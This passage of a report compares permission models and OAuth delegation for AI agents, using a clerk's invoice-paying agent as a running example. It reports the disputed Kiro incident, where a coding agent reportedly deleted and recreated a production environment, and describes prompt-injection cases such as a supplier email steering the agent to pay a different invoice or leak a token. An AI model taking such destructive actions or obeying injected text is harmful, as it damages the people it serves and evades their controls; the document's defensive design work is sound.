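An administrator could make the role check catch these requests by adding the missing facts to the role itself. For example, Dana's agent could have one role for paying invoices and another for answering suppliers' questions. If the company's 200 employees each use agents for 30 kinds of task, it needs 200 × 30 = 6,000 roles, even before it limits any role to a particular invoice.

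This is known as role explosion. Sandhu and colleagues considered it a "formidable task" to manage the hundreds or thousands of roles in large systems of the 1990s, and those systems served far more people than Dana's company employs. Each new employee would add 30 roles, and each new kind of task would add 200. Spending two minutes a year reviewing each role would take 200 hours. If each role also named an invoice, a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month would create 12,000 more roles a year, each useful for a few minutes.

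Dana's agent should have only the permissions that Dana has and the task also needs. The basic model has no operation for finding this overlap. A session has the combined permissions of all its active roles, so if the agent activated "acting for Dana" and "paying invoices" together, it could still do everything Dana can, including reading every supplier file. One role for each employee and one for each kind of task, 230 in all, are therefore not enough. An administrator has to work out the overlap for every combination of employee and task and save each result as a role, so the number of roles is the number of employees multiplied by the number of kinds of task.

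RBAC also loses its efficiency here, because that depends on many people sharing a role, and each of these 6,000 roles would have one member. Creating a role with ten permissions and assigning the agent to it takes eleven entries, while giving the agent those permissions directly takes ten.

The company would need far fewer roles if they didn't specify which clerk an agent was working for. All the clerks have the same permissions, so a single role for paying invoices would cover their agents. But then the payment service couldn't distinguish one clerk's agent from another's, and the check could not detect a request from someone who had no right to make it.

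### Permissions for a plan that does not exist yet

Even if the company were willing to maintain 6,000 roles, someone would still have to decide which permissions each role should have. Ferraiolo and Kuhn could assume this was possible because their transactions were fixed procedures. A savings deposit, for example, always updates the savings database and a log. When its designers write it, they decide which data it uses, and the organisation tests and certifies it before anyone runs it. An administrator who gives tellers the deposit transaction therefore knows what they can do with it.

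Wei and Xiong argue that an agent in effect decides for itself what its role means, because it has no fixed procedure. Suppose Dana's agent pays invoice 731 and the email with the receipt bounces. The agent could look for another address in old mail, search the web, upload the receipt to Northfield's customer website, or ask a colleague in purchasing. Each option needs different permissions, and nobody knew the agent would need any of them until the email bounced.

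The administrator could give the role the permissions for every plausible plan. Suppose there are five plans, and each needs two permissions that all the plans share and two of its own. The role then needs 2 + (5 × 2) = 12 permissions, although any one run uses only four. The other eight are there in case the agent chooses another plan, but the agent could also misuse them if it makes a mistake or somebody tricks it. A narrower role would be safer, but the agent would fail more often, and people would ask the administrator to widen the role.

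How much this matters depends on the tool. "Pay invoice" is close to one of Ferraiolo and Kuhn's transactions, in that it does one thing and its designers can build checks into it. The effect of "send mail" depends almost entirely on what the agent writes and to whom. A tool that runs any command on a server is the hardest case, because a single permission covers everything from listing files to deleting them all.

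A role also doesn't control how an agent combines permitted steps. It can allow an agent to read supplier files and to send mail, but it contains no rule about reading a file and then mailing its contents. Sandhu and colleagues placed control over sequences of operations outside RBAC and expected designers to build it on top. Tallam adds a case in which several agents each retrieve data they are allowed to see, and another agent combines the results into an answer that the user may not be entitled to see. This can happen without an attacker.

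Clerks also have to improvise, for example when an email bounces, and companies have given them broad roles for decades without disaster. A broad role is tolerable for a clerk because the company doesn't rely on the role alone. Sandhu and colleagues describe organisations as assigning people to roles according to their responsibilities and qualifications, and a role may represent a competence, as with a pharmacist. The company has interviewed and trained Dana, who would probably notice that sending one supplier's prices to another is a bad idea, and who could be fired for it. When an administrator copies Dana's role to an agent, the agent gets the same permissions, but the company's reasons for trusting Dana don't apply to it.

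NIST observes that overly broad role-based permissions were a problem long before agents, partly because people tend to accumulate permissions over time. It expects agents to make the problem worse, since they work faster than people and may try several unexpected ways to reach a goal. For example, Dana might go years without opening most of the supplier files, but an agent looking for an address could open all of them in a minute.

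### The case for keeping roles

Defenders of RBAC can reply that much of this criticism applies to careless use of it. The company could divide a large accounts-payable role into smaller roles for paying invoices, reading supplier files and sending mail, and the agent could activate only the ones it needs. Sessions exist partly for this purpose. Sandhu and colleagues recommend that someone with a powerful role keep it switched off until a task requires it. If the agent paid invoice 731 in a session without the mail role, it could not send mail during that session.

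However, in the basic model, the user decides which roles to activate and can change them during the session. If the agent controls the session, an injected instruction that leads it to send mail could also lead it to activate the mail role first. To prevent this, the company would need a constraint on the session, or a separate program that chooses the roles without the agent's influence. Even then, the smallest role for paying invoices would still let the agent pay invoice 713.

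Roles can also take parameters. An administrator could write one template for paying invoice *i*, up to amount *a*, to supplier *v*. For Dana's task, the system would fill in 731, $480 and Northfield. About 30 templates would replace the 6,000 handwritten roles, and the payment service could refuse to pay invoice 713. The definition allows this, since Sandhu and colleagues allowed the form of permissions to vary by system and accepted ones as narrow as a single field of a single record.

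This is the best technical reply, though it gives up much of what made RBAC simple. Someone has to supply the values when Dana makes the request, and no administrator will be available to do that for every invoice. If Dana supplies them, she is passing a permission to the agent, which Ferraiolo and Kuhn designed roles to prevent. The payment service also has to check each request against those values. Once the template also includes a time limit and a maximum number of payments, it is hard to distinguish from attribute-based access control, which decides each request by rules about such properties.

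RBAC is better suited to setting an outer limit. Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rule, a user can run a transaction *only if* the role includes it, so the organisation can add further restrictions. Their example is a trainee supervisor who has the supervisor role but may use only some of its transactions. An agent could be restricted in much the same way. Sandhu and colleagues likewise describe systems that combine RBAC with other controls and allow a request only if every control permits it, which produces the overlap that active roles alone cannot.

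A role used as an outer limit only has to exclude what the agent should never do under any task. Suppose that "ap-agent" has its own role with a limit of $1,000 per invoice, and 60 approved invoices below that limit are waiting, worth $24,000 in total. If every other control fails, the agent can pay those 60 invoices too early or against Dana's wishes, but it cannot pay the $9,200 invoice or change a supplier's bank details. The sponsor can read that role in a few minutes and understand the worst that could happen. This is much harder to work out from a set of detailed rules for individual tasks, so it seems sensible to keep the role even after adding those rules.

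The remaining argument for RBAC is that many failures blamed on roles come from configuring them badly. A dispute over an outage at Amazon is a good test of this argument.

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent had played a part in an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a customer-facing system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the engineer's permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval for the changes, which AWS would normally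 have required.

Amazon published a reply the next day, confirming an interruption in December but describing it as extremely limited. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer in one region. Customers use that service to see what they are spending. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon also said AI tools were involved by coincidence and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it differently.

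The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest, since both include an outage, an AI tool and an engineer with a lot of access. The newspaper's unnamed sources claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment, which Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its reply. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the permissions, but its explanation may still be correct.

If the engineer was never supposed to be able to delete that environment, this was a misconfiguration and the defenders of RBAC are right about it. A correct role would have blocked the deletion, whether the engineer or Kiro attempted it, without a new permission model or any information about the task.

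But some engineers occasionally need to delete environments, so a correctly configured role for them includes that permission. An agent that inherits the role can delete an environment during a minor repair, and the role check will pass. Amazon is right that the same permissions would let a person do this, but an experienced engineer asked for a small fix may be much less likely to consider deleting the whole system. A role that was safe enough for that engineer may therefore not be safe enough for an agent.

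There is little public evidence on how often this happens. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it knew of no sign that AI tools led to more errors. The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference to AI was removed before the staff meeting on the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of them involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

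Besides correcting the role, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that customers rely on. The Decoder thinks this fits poorly with the claim of simple user error, but companies often add safeguards after a user error, so it is weak evidence against Amazon's account. It does suggest that Amazon did not consider a corrected role sufficient. A role can keep an engineer's agent from ever deleting an environment, but if the job sometimes requires a deletion, someone or something still has to judge whether a particular deletion is needed.

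## Which other permission models can describe an agent's task?

A role leaves out facts that a system needs to decide whether to allow a particular payment or deletion. Five other permission models can supply some of those facts. They base decisions on attributes, relationships, tokens, past use or effects. Only the effects-based model was originally designed for AI agents, but each of the five can describe at least part of what Dana asked for.

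### Attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each request by applying rules to facts about it. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "status: approved". In NIST's definition, the rules can use attributes of the actor and the resource, as well as "environment conditions" such as the time or the current threat level. For example, a hospital could let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner in cardiology gets access as soon as someone records their job and department, without a change to the rule.

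NIST regards access control lists and roles as special cases of ABAC. An access control list uses only the attribute "identity", and role-based access control (RBAC) uses only the attribute "role". A company can therefore keep Dana's role and add conditions to it.

Cedar is an open-source language for writing such rules, and Amazon's cloud business uses it in its own products, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Cedar*. A Cedar rule begins with "permit" or "forbid", names a principal, an action and a resource, and can then add conditions. The word "context" refers to facts about the request itself. A rule for paying invoices might look like this:

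```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ap-agent",
  action == Action::"PayInvoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.task.requester in Role::"accounts-payable" &&
  resource == context.task.invoice &&
  resource.status == "approved" &&
  context.amount == context.task.amount &&
  context.time < context.task.expires
};
```

Here "context.task" is a record of what Dana asked for, containing Dana's name, invoice 731, $480 and an expiry time, such as noon. All five conditions must hold, so the agent can do only what both Dana's role and the task allow. The basic role model could not compute this overlap. The agent cannot pay invoice 713, because that is not the invoice in the task record. The rule doesn't mention Dana or invoice 731, so it works for every clerk and every invoice. A company with 30 kinds of task would need roughly 30 such rules instead of 6,000 roles.

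Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. An administrator could forbid "ap-agent" to pay more than $1,000, and that limit would hold even if a colleague later wrote a "permit" rule that mistakenly allowed larger payments.

Rules are harder to review than roles because a rule's result depends on data that keeps changing. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that software can translate the rules into logical formulas and answer some questions about them automatically. In their example, a to-do list application has rules that forbid interns to create lists, and a developer rewrites them. The analysis detects that the new rules also stop interns from seeing the lists they already own, and it produces a sample request that shows the difference. In their tests, answering a question of this kind took 75 milliseconds on average.

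However, a rule is only as reliable as the attributes it uses. If the agent could write to the task record, it could add invoice 713. If a second rule let the agent send mail only to the address in the supplier's file, an agent that could edit that file could change the address and then send the mail, and the rules would allow both steps. NIST suggests recording how fresh and trustworthy each attribute is. It also warns that a system can lose accountability if it approves requests by attributes without recording which user made them.

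A Cedar rule also cannot count how many times an agent has done something, because evaluating a rule never changes any data. If the agent mails the receipt fifty times before noon, the rule returns the same decision each time. For the rule to stop this, another program would have to keep a count and supply it as an attribute.

### Relationships

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) allows a request if a permitted chain of relationships connects the actor to the resource. The best-known example is Google's Zanzibar (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019, *Zanzibar*), which checks permissions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other services. It stores more than two trillion permission records and answers over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds.

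Each record, called a relation tuple, has the form *object#relation@user*. The user can be an individual or a set, such as everyone who has a certain relation to another object. Zanzibar identifies individuals by number, but with names instead, Dana's task could look like this:

```
task:881#requester@dana
task:881#agent@ap-agent
invoice:731#payer@task:881#agent
invoice:731#clerk@group:accounts-payable#member
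group:accounts-payable#member@dana
```

The third line makes whoever is the agent for task 881 a payer of invoice 731. When the payment service checks whether "ap-agent" is a payer of that invoice, Zanzibar finds that it is the agent for task 881 and returns yes. It returns no for invoice 713, because no tuple connects that invoice to the task.

The last two lines establish that Dana is a clerk who may deal with the invoice, which the payment service has to check separately. Zanzibar can compute the overlap between two sets of users, but here one set contains an agent and the other contains people, so they do not overlap.

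ReBAC works well for permissions that follow the structure of an organisation. If Dana moves to another department, an administrator deletes one tuple, and Dana loses access to every invoice that the group could handle. An application can also define general rules, such as allowing anyone who can view a folder to view the documents in it.

Zanzibar also has to handle permissions that change while people are working. Pang and colleagues call one version of this the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the security team removes Dana's agent from the list of those who can read the Northfield file, and a colleague then adds new bank details to the file. If a server in another data centre still has the old list, the agent could read the new details. To prevent this, Zanzibar gives the application a time-stamped token to store with each new version of a file. Later checks must use permissions at least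 as recent as that token. Before anyone changes a file, Zanzibar checks the latest permissions, and a payment service would presumably need to do the same before making a payment.

A tuple either exists or it doesn't, so it can't express the $480 limit, the noon deadline or a limit on the number of payments. Somebody has to add the tuples for task 881 when Dana makes the request and delete them when the agent finishes. Tallam adds that Zanzibar and its successors do not natively cover agents that act for one another. The example above suggests that a company can model simple delegation itself by treating the task as an object, but it has to design the relations and keep them up to date.

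### Capabilities

A capability system allows a request if the agent presents a token that covers it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published an early design of this kind in 1966.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the access matrix hides a difference between capabilities and access control lists. The matrix shows permissions at one moment but not how programs use them, so the two look like different ways of storing the same permissions. With access control lists, a program names a file, and the system separately checks whether the program may open it. A capability both names the file and carries the permission, so a program cannot request a file for which it has no capability.

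For Dana's task, the company could issue two capabilities. One would let the agent pay invoice 731, for exactly $480, and the other would let it send the receipt to Northfield. If an email tells the agent to pay invoice 713 as well, the agent cannot request that payment, because knowing an invoice number does not give it a capability. If the agent were using Dana's login, the payment might go through, because all of Dana's permissions would apply to whatever the agent requested. Miller and colleagues call such permissions "ambient authority".

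A confused deputy is a program tricked by one party into using authority it holds from another. The original example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program. It had permission to write to a file of billing records called BILL, and users could tell it where to save some of its output. By naming BILL, a user could make the compiler overwrite the billing records, which the user had no permission to touch. In a capability system, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and would not have one for BILL.

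Capabilities also suit agents that start many short-lived helpers. Whoever maintains an access control list must know which actors exist, so most systems list accounts rather than individual runs of a program. A capability system treats each run as a separate actor that can do only what its capabilities allow.

Miller and colleagues argue that a long-standing criticism of capabilities, that they spread uncontrollably, is true only if a program can copy a capability as ordinary text. In most capability systems, the operating system or programming language keeps capabilities separate from data, and a program can pass one on only to programs it has permission to contact.

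The reply is less reassuring for AI agents, because a language model works with text. If the host puts a payment token in the model's text, someone could trick the agent into pasting it into an email, and the recipient could then use it. So the host has to keep the real tokens away from the model and show it only labels, such as "pay_731". Wei and Xiong assign this to a separate component, the credential custodian, which makes approved calls on the agent's behalf.

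The company can make a capability revocable by placing a small forwarding program between the agent and the payment service. The agent's capability gives access only to the forwarder. When the company switches the forwarder off, the capability stops working for the agent and for anyone who received a copy. The forwarder could also stop after one payment, or at noon, but a reviewer would have to read its code to find that limit.

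The capability does not identify Dana, and the payment service accepts it without checking who is behind the request. The capability would therefore still work if Dana lost the accounts-payable role at 11:00 and nobody switched off the forwarder. A rule that no one may pay an invoice they approved would also be hard to enforce, because the service would have to know who approved the invoice and who was paying it.

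### Usage control

An ordinary permission stays the same however often someone uses it. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes permissions that change with use. Its examples from digital media include the right to print a book twice or to use $10 worth of a service.

The model combines three kinds of requirement. Authorizations are rules about attributes of the actor and the resource. Obligations are things the actor must do before or during use, such as accepting an agreement. Some other systems also use the word for things to be done after approval. Conditions concern the environment, such as business hours. The system can check all three before use begins or while it continues.

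The main addition to ABAC is that using a permission can change an attribute. Dana's payment could follow this rule:

```
allow the agent to pay invoice 731 only if
    payments_left(invoice 731) ≥ 1
    and amount = $480
    and status(invoice 731) = approved

before the payment:
    payments_left(invoice 731) := payments_left(invoice 731) − 1
```

The count starts at 1 and drops to 0 after one payment, so the next request fails. A similar count for the receipt would prevent fifty emails.

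Checks during use matter most for long tasks. If the security team withdraws the agent's permission halfway through a large export of invoices, these checks allow the system to stop the export.

Counting can also limit the damage a fast agent does after losing its permission. An agent that makes ten payments a minute with a token valid for an hour could make up to 600 after the company decides to stop it. If it had to renew its permission after every five payments, it could make at most five, however fast it worked. Tallam describes a 2026 proof of this limit by Parakhin, who found 120 times fewer unauthorised operations with count-based revocation than with expiry times.

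Park and Sandhu left delegation and administration for later work, and for simplicity they treated the actor as an individual human. A company would have to add its own attribute for "acting for Dana". The model also describes operations on resources, so "send mail" could cover both a harmless receipt and a list of competitors' prices unless someone writes further rules to distinguish the two.

### Two copies of the agent and one payment

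A stored count can fail if two copies of the agent use it at the same time. Suppose the first copy is slow to respond, so the host starts a second. Both are about to pay invoice 731.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B | Payments left, as stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the count and finds 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | Checks the count and finds 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Sets the count to 0 and pays $480 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Sets the count to 0 and pays $480 | 0 |

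The company has now paid Northfield $960, and the stored count of 0 looks correct. The payment service may have its own rule against paying an invoice twice, but that rule can fail in the same way if both copies read "unpaid" before either payment changes the invoice's status to "paid". Giving each copy its own count would not help, because both counts would start at 1.

Park and Sandhu mention that a system may need a lock to make such updates safe, but they deliberately left out how the lock would work. *Specifying a Usage Control System* lists concurrency (several things happening at once) among the reasons these systems are hard to specify precisely.

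The remedy is to make the check and the update atomic, so that no other request can come between them. In Wei and Xiong's design, all copies of the agent and all its helpers share a ledger, which reserves a payment before anyone makes it. If *B* is the budget, the ledger accepts a reservation only if this remains true afterwards:

reserved + committed ≤ *B*

Dana's budget is one payment, so *B* = 1. When copy A requests a reservation for a payment, the total goes from 0 to 1, and the ledger accepts the request. Copy B's request would bring the total to 2, so the ledger refuses it. When copy A pays, its reservation becomes a commitment, and the total is still 1.

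If copy A pays but never receives the confirmation, it may try again under the same reservation and pay twice. To prevent this, each payment carries an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same for every attempt. If the payment service has already processed that key, it does not pay again.

Wei and Xiong prove that, under these arrangements, committed spending never exceeds the budget, regardless of timing or how many helpers the agent starts. They assume that reservations are atomic, that no payment goes ahead when the ledger is unavailable, and that services either recognise repeated keys or can report what happened to an earlier attempt. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the ledger counts it as spent until someone finds out. This is safe, but an outage could block legitimate payments.

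A budget for each task does not limit the total across tasks. Twenty tasks of $480 each would cost $9,600 without any task exceeding its budget. Wei and Xiong solve this with a second budget that covers all of a principal's tasks. If Dana's agents shared $5,000, the ledger would accept ten tasks, totaling $4,800, and refuse the eleventh.

### Effect-based grants

Most permissions name an operation that a tool offers, such as "send mail". Wei and Xiong propose granting authority over effects instead, meaning what an action changes or discloses in the world. They call their model AGAC, for "agentic access control". An effect has four parts:

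*e* = (*act*, *r*, *recipients*, *δ*)

These are an action (such as read, write, disclose or spend), the resource, the recipients if there are any, and an amount if there is one. Dana's task needs four effects:

- read invoice 731
- read the Northfield file
- spend $480 on invoice 731, paid to Northfield
- disclose the receipt for invoice 731 to Northfield

Listing effects can reveal hidden disclosures. For example, if the agent's language model runs on another company's servers, reading the Northfield file also discloses it to that company, and the grant must allow that disclosure too.

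A grant collects the permitted effects and their limits. Wei and Xiong define it as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

*γ* = ⟨*issuer*, *subject*, *task*, *C*, *O*, *X*, *Δ*, ver(*γ*)⟩

| Part | Meaning | In Dana's task |
|---|---|---|
| *issuer* | Who gives the authority | Dana |
| *subject* | Who receives it | "ap-agent" |
| *task* | What it is for | Pay invoice 731 and mail the receipt |
| *C* | The permitted effects | The four effects above |
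| *O* | Facts that must hold first | A colleague has approved the invoice |
| *X* | Which sources may settle which details | The supplier file may supply Northfield's address, but an email may not |
| *Δ* | Limits on time, use and delegation | Until noon, one payment, one email, no helpers |
| ver(*γ*) | The version of the grant | 1 |

Revoking a grant moves it to a new version, and the system refuses new actions under the old one. Revocation cannot recall information the agent has already sent.

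To enforce the grant, the system has to know what effects a tool call could have. An effect contract is a signed statement of this for one version of a service. For a call *c*, the contract *κ*(*c*) is a set of effects, and it must include everything that could actually happen:

Effects(*c*) ⊆ *κ*(*c*)

The contract must list every effect the action could have, and it may list some that don't occur. For example, the contract for mailing the receipt to Northfield could be "disclose the receipt to Northfield". If the mail service also sends a copy to an outside archive, the contract must also list that disclosure, which the grant would not cover.

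For some services, the contract can't specify how a call's effects depend on its details. A mail service's contract, for example, might specify only that sending mail can disclose anything to anyone. Dana's grant doesn't allow that, so the system would refuse to send even a harmless receipt. The company would then have to widen the grant, find a more precise contract or send the receipt by hand.

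### The Permit test

The system allows a plan *π*, which is a series of calls, if it passes this test:

Permit(*π*, *γ*, *σ*) ⟺ *Ê*(*π*) ⊆ *C* ∧ (for every call *c* in *π*, *κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*) ∧ *O* is satisfied ∧ the data flows are allowed ∧ the ledger accepts the reservation

The symbol ∧ means "and". *Ê*(*π*) is the combined set of effects in the contracts for all the planned calls, and *σ* is the current state, including the ledger's reservations. The test requires that the whole plan and each call in it fit within the grant, and that someone has approved the invoice. It also requires that data go only where its labels and the grant allow, and that enough of the budget remain.

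At any one moment, the requirements on the plan and on its calls are equivalent, because every call's effects are in *C* exactly when the combined effects are. But the system checks them at different times. It checks the plan before the agent starts, which gives the agent a chance to find a better one. If the agent intends to convert the receipt with an outside service, for example, the plan would disclose the receipt to that service, and the system can look for a plan that doesn't. The system then checks each call again just before carrying it out, in case the plan, the tool or the grant has changed.

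Wei and Xiong prove that, whatever the agent reads, the test permits only effects that the grant already lists. Suppose a supplier's email tells the agent to pay invoice 713. The agent may believe it and make the call, but the contract for that call includes spending $9,200 on an invoice that the grant does not list, so the test fails. A fake grant in the email would also fail, because it would lack a valid signature. The result assumes that grants and contracts arrive signed, through a channel separate from everything the agent reads, and that an enforcement point tests every call.

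Text can still influence what the agent does within the grant. If Dana had allowed the agent to send the receipt to either of two addresses, an injected instruction could determine which one the agent used. It could also cause the agent to do nothing. The proof limits what an attacker can achieve but does not guarantee that Northfield gets paid.

A second result concerns the effects that occur, rather than those the test permits. If every contract is true and every effect passes through an enforcement point, then every effect that occurs is in the grant. Wei and Xiong call this the soundness of mediation. The proof takes only a couple of lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

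The weak point is the assumption that the contracts are true. A company may be able to inspect its own payment service, but it usually can't inspect an outside mail provider's systems. Someone would have to assemble that provider's contract from its documentation, its observed behaviour, any available code and comparisons between versions. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that such contracts are "assembled, not proven". If a provider started sending copies of messages to an analytics firm without announcing a new version, the old contract would be false but the test would still pass. An attacker who stole a contract signer's key could also issue false contracts until someone revoked the key.

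Wei and Xiong specify the model and propose six test tasks, along with measurements such as the share of the granted effects that a task actually uses. They report no results, so the claim that agents would complete ordinary work under such grants is untested. They also do not estimate what the ledger, the custodian and the collection of contracts would cost to run.

Even if the contracts are accurate, the grant still has to describe what Dana meant. If somebody mistranslates the request and writes 713 instead of 731, the system will enforce the mistake exactly. The system also can't verify whether Northfield delivered the goods or whether the colleague should have approved the invoice.

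### Comparing the models

The table compares the models, as their designers described them, on the six facts missing from the accounts-payable role. Most of these systems allow extensions, so "no" means a company would have to add something.

| Fact about the task | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC | Capabilities | Usage control | Effect-based grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For whom the agent acts | No | Yes, as an attribute | Yes, with a separate check on Dana | No | Yes, as an added attribute | Yes, as the issuer |
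| Which task | No | Yes, from a trusted task record | Yes, if the task is an object | Only through the choice of tokens | Yes, as an attribute | Yes |
| Which invoice and recipient | Only with a role for each | Yes | Yes, but not the amount | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many times | No | Only if another program counts | No | Only if a forwarder counts | Yes, if updates are atomic | Yes, across all copies |
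| Until when | No | Yes | Only when someone deletes the tuple | Only when a forwarder stops | Yes, even during use | Yes, for new actions |
| Who prompted the request | No | No | No | No, but the tokens limit the harm | No | Partly, since text cannot widen the grant |

The model in the right-hand column looks best, but it is the only one of the six with no record of use. Google and Amazon run ReBAC and ABAC on a large scale, and companies have used roles for decades. A company that needs to control agents now would therefore have to combine older models and add a shared ledger where it needs to limit spending.

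### Why companies combine models

Different people maintain different kinds of permission, and some kinds change more often than others. An administrator may revise a role once a year, relationships change when people switch teams, and an invoice's status may change several times a day. The details of Dana's task matter for only one morning. A company that tried to keep all of this in a single model would either rewrite its roles for every invoice or repeat its general policies in every grant.

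A role kept as an outer limit can also guard against a mistaken grant. If Dana asked the agent to pay invoice 731 but somebody entered the grant for invoice 713, which is for $9,200, the $1,000 ceiling in the agent's role would still block the payment. If the role were too broad, a correct grant would still restrict the agent to invoice 731.

One system can combine several permission models. Cutler and colleagues combine role-based, attribute-based and relationship-based rules in one small Cedar application. Wei and Xiong's model can also include these older models. For a single call with a fixed set of operations, their test reduces to an ordinary access check, and a company could derive the permitted effects from roles or attributes.

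But the checks have to work together, because a restriction can disappear when a request moves between systems, as when the instruction to mail Alice became a general credential for sending mail. Wei and Xiong prove that if systems drop the restrictions they cannot express, the result can only become more permissive. They recommend sending the labels and a fingerprint of the original restrictions with each request, so that the receiving system can detect whether any were lost. The protocols that agents now use to reach tools and other agents have no standard fields for this information.

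A request can also pass every layer and still be part of something harmful. An agent might, for example, make forty permitted requests, each for one supplier's price, and end up with the complete price list. Tallam describes an attack that splits a forbidden job into steps that are harmless on their own. It succeeded in 71% of attempts across 14 business scenarios. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues named two main unsolved problems in authorising agents: limiting such combinations of requests, and enforcing decisions while an agent is running.

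## How does a person lend authority to an agent, and how is it passed on?

The payment service and the mail system can use a precise description of Dana's task only if they receive it. The agent has to present a credential to each, usually an OAuth token today. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical example of an online calendar that reads its user's travel plans from an airline. Like an unattended agent, the calendar has to keep working while the user is offline.

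### An OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth involves four parties. If Dana wants the agent to send mail, Dana is the "resource owner", the agent's host program is the "client", and the mail system is the "resource server". The fourth is the "authorization server", which issues tokens and is often part of the company's login service.

1. The host sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a request for a scope, which is a short label for a kind of access, such as "mail.send".
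2. Dana signs in there, so the host never sees the password. The server shows Dana what the host wants, and Dana agrees.
3. The server sends the browser back to the host with a code that works only once.
4. The host sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with a secret that proves it started the request. Someone who intercepted the code could not use it without the secret.
5. The server returns an access token, which might last an hour. It may add a refresh token, with which the host can get new access tokens without asking Dana again.
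6. The host attaches the access token to each request. The mail system checks that the token is genuine, current, intended for this system and broad enough in scope.

The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools, has adopted this process and requires the secret in step 4, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. Giving the agent a token is much better than giving it Dana's password, because the token allows only part of what Dana can do and the company can cancel it without locking Dana out.

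### What the scope leaves out

Dana agreed to one message to Northfield with one receipt attached, but the scope "mail.send" covers any message to anyone. The mail system therefore cannot check whether Dana approved the recipient, and all six steps would succeed even if the agent mailed another supplier's prices to a stranger. A company could define a scope for each recipient, but it would soon have as many scopes as it would have had roles.

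Rich authorization requests, which became an internet standard in 2023 as RFC 9396, replace the label with a structured description. The host could ask for this:

```
[
  { "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "invoice": "731",
    "amount": "480.00 USD",
    "payee": "Northfield Supplies" },
  { "type": "mail",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient": "accounts@northfield.example",
    "attachment": "receipt-731",
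    "max_messages": 1 }
]
```

Dana can now see the invoice and the amount on the approval page, and the payment service can receive the same details with the token and refuse to pay invoice 713. However, each service still has to enforce the description. The mail system has to interpret "recipient", compare it with the actual message, and count messages to enforce "max_messages". The standard leaves most of these fields for each service to define, so two payment services may describe the same payment differently.

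Support is also incomplete. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, wrote in August that Duende, which sells authorization software, was still considering the feature. DeCock also describes an early draft that would depend on the feature. Under that draft, a bank could answer an agent's request for a $5,000 transfer with a signed description of the transfer. Once the right person had approved it, the agent would get a token for that transfer only. The agent could not reword the description without invalidating the bank's signature.

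### Naming the agent in the token

An agent often reaches a service through an intermediary. Dana's agent might call a tool server, which then calls the mail system. If the tool server forwards the token it received, the mail system cannot tell who is calling. In October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reported that the Model Context Protocol had not fully standardised this second call, so developers often built their own solutions.

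Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a general way to do it, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program gives the authorization server a token it already has and gets a new one for the next service. In the version they call impersonation, the new token identifies only Dana. In delegation, an "act" claim (a claim is a statement inside a token) also identifies the agent:

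```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "mail.company.example",
  "scope": "mail.send",
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent" }
}
```

Here "sub" is the person whose authority the agent is using, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "act" is the current actor. Dana's original token can include a "may_act" claim that lists who may act for Dana, so the authorization server can reject other programs.

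If the agent passes the work to a helper, the new token can nest the agent's "act" claim inside the helper's. But the standard treats earlier actors as informational, and a service may base its decision only on Dana and the current actor. The standard also does not define how to check a whole chain of hand-overs. McGuinness (2026) adds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that different kinds of token still lack a consistent way to represent actors. Token exchange supplies the agent's name, but the scope in this token is still "mail.send", which does not specify the recipient, so the company also needs rich authorization details.

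### Carrying the task from one service to the next

Even inside one company, a payment may pass through a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger before it reaches the bank. A faulty or hacked service could change the amount. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the first service exchange Dana's access token for a signed token that lasts minutes or less. The new token contains Dana's identity, the purpose of the transaction and selected details of the original call, such as invoice 731 and $480. Every later service gets the same token and can check the request against it.

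Because the token stays the same, a later service can detect if one in the middle changes $480 to $4,800. It also means that no service receives less authority than the one before it. The token works only within one "trust domain", a group of systems under common security policies. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, suggests adding one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it.

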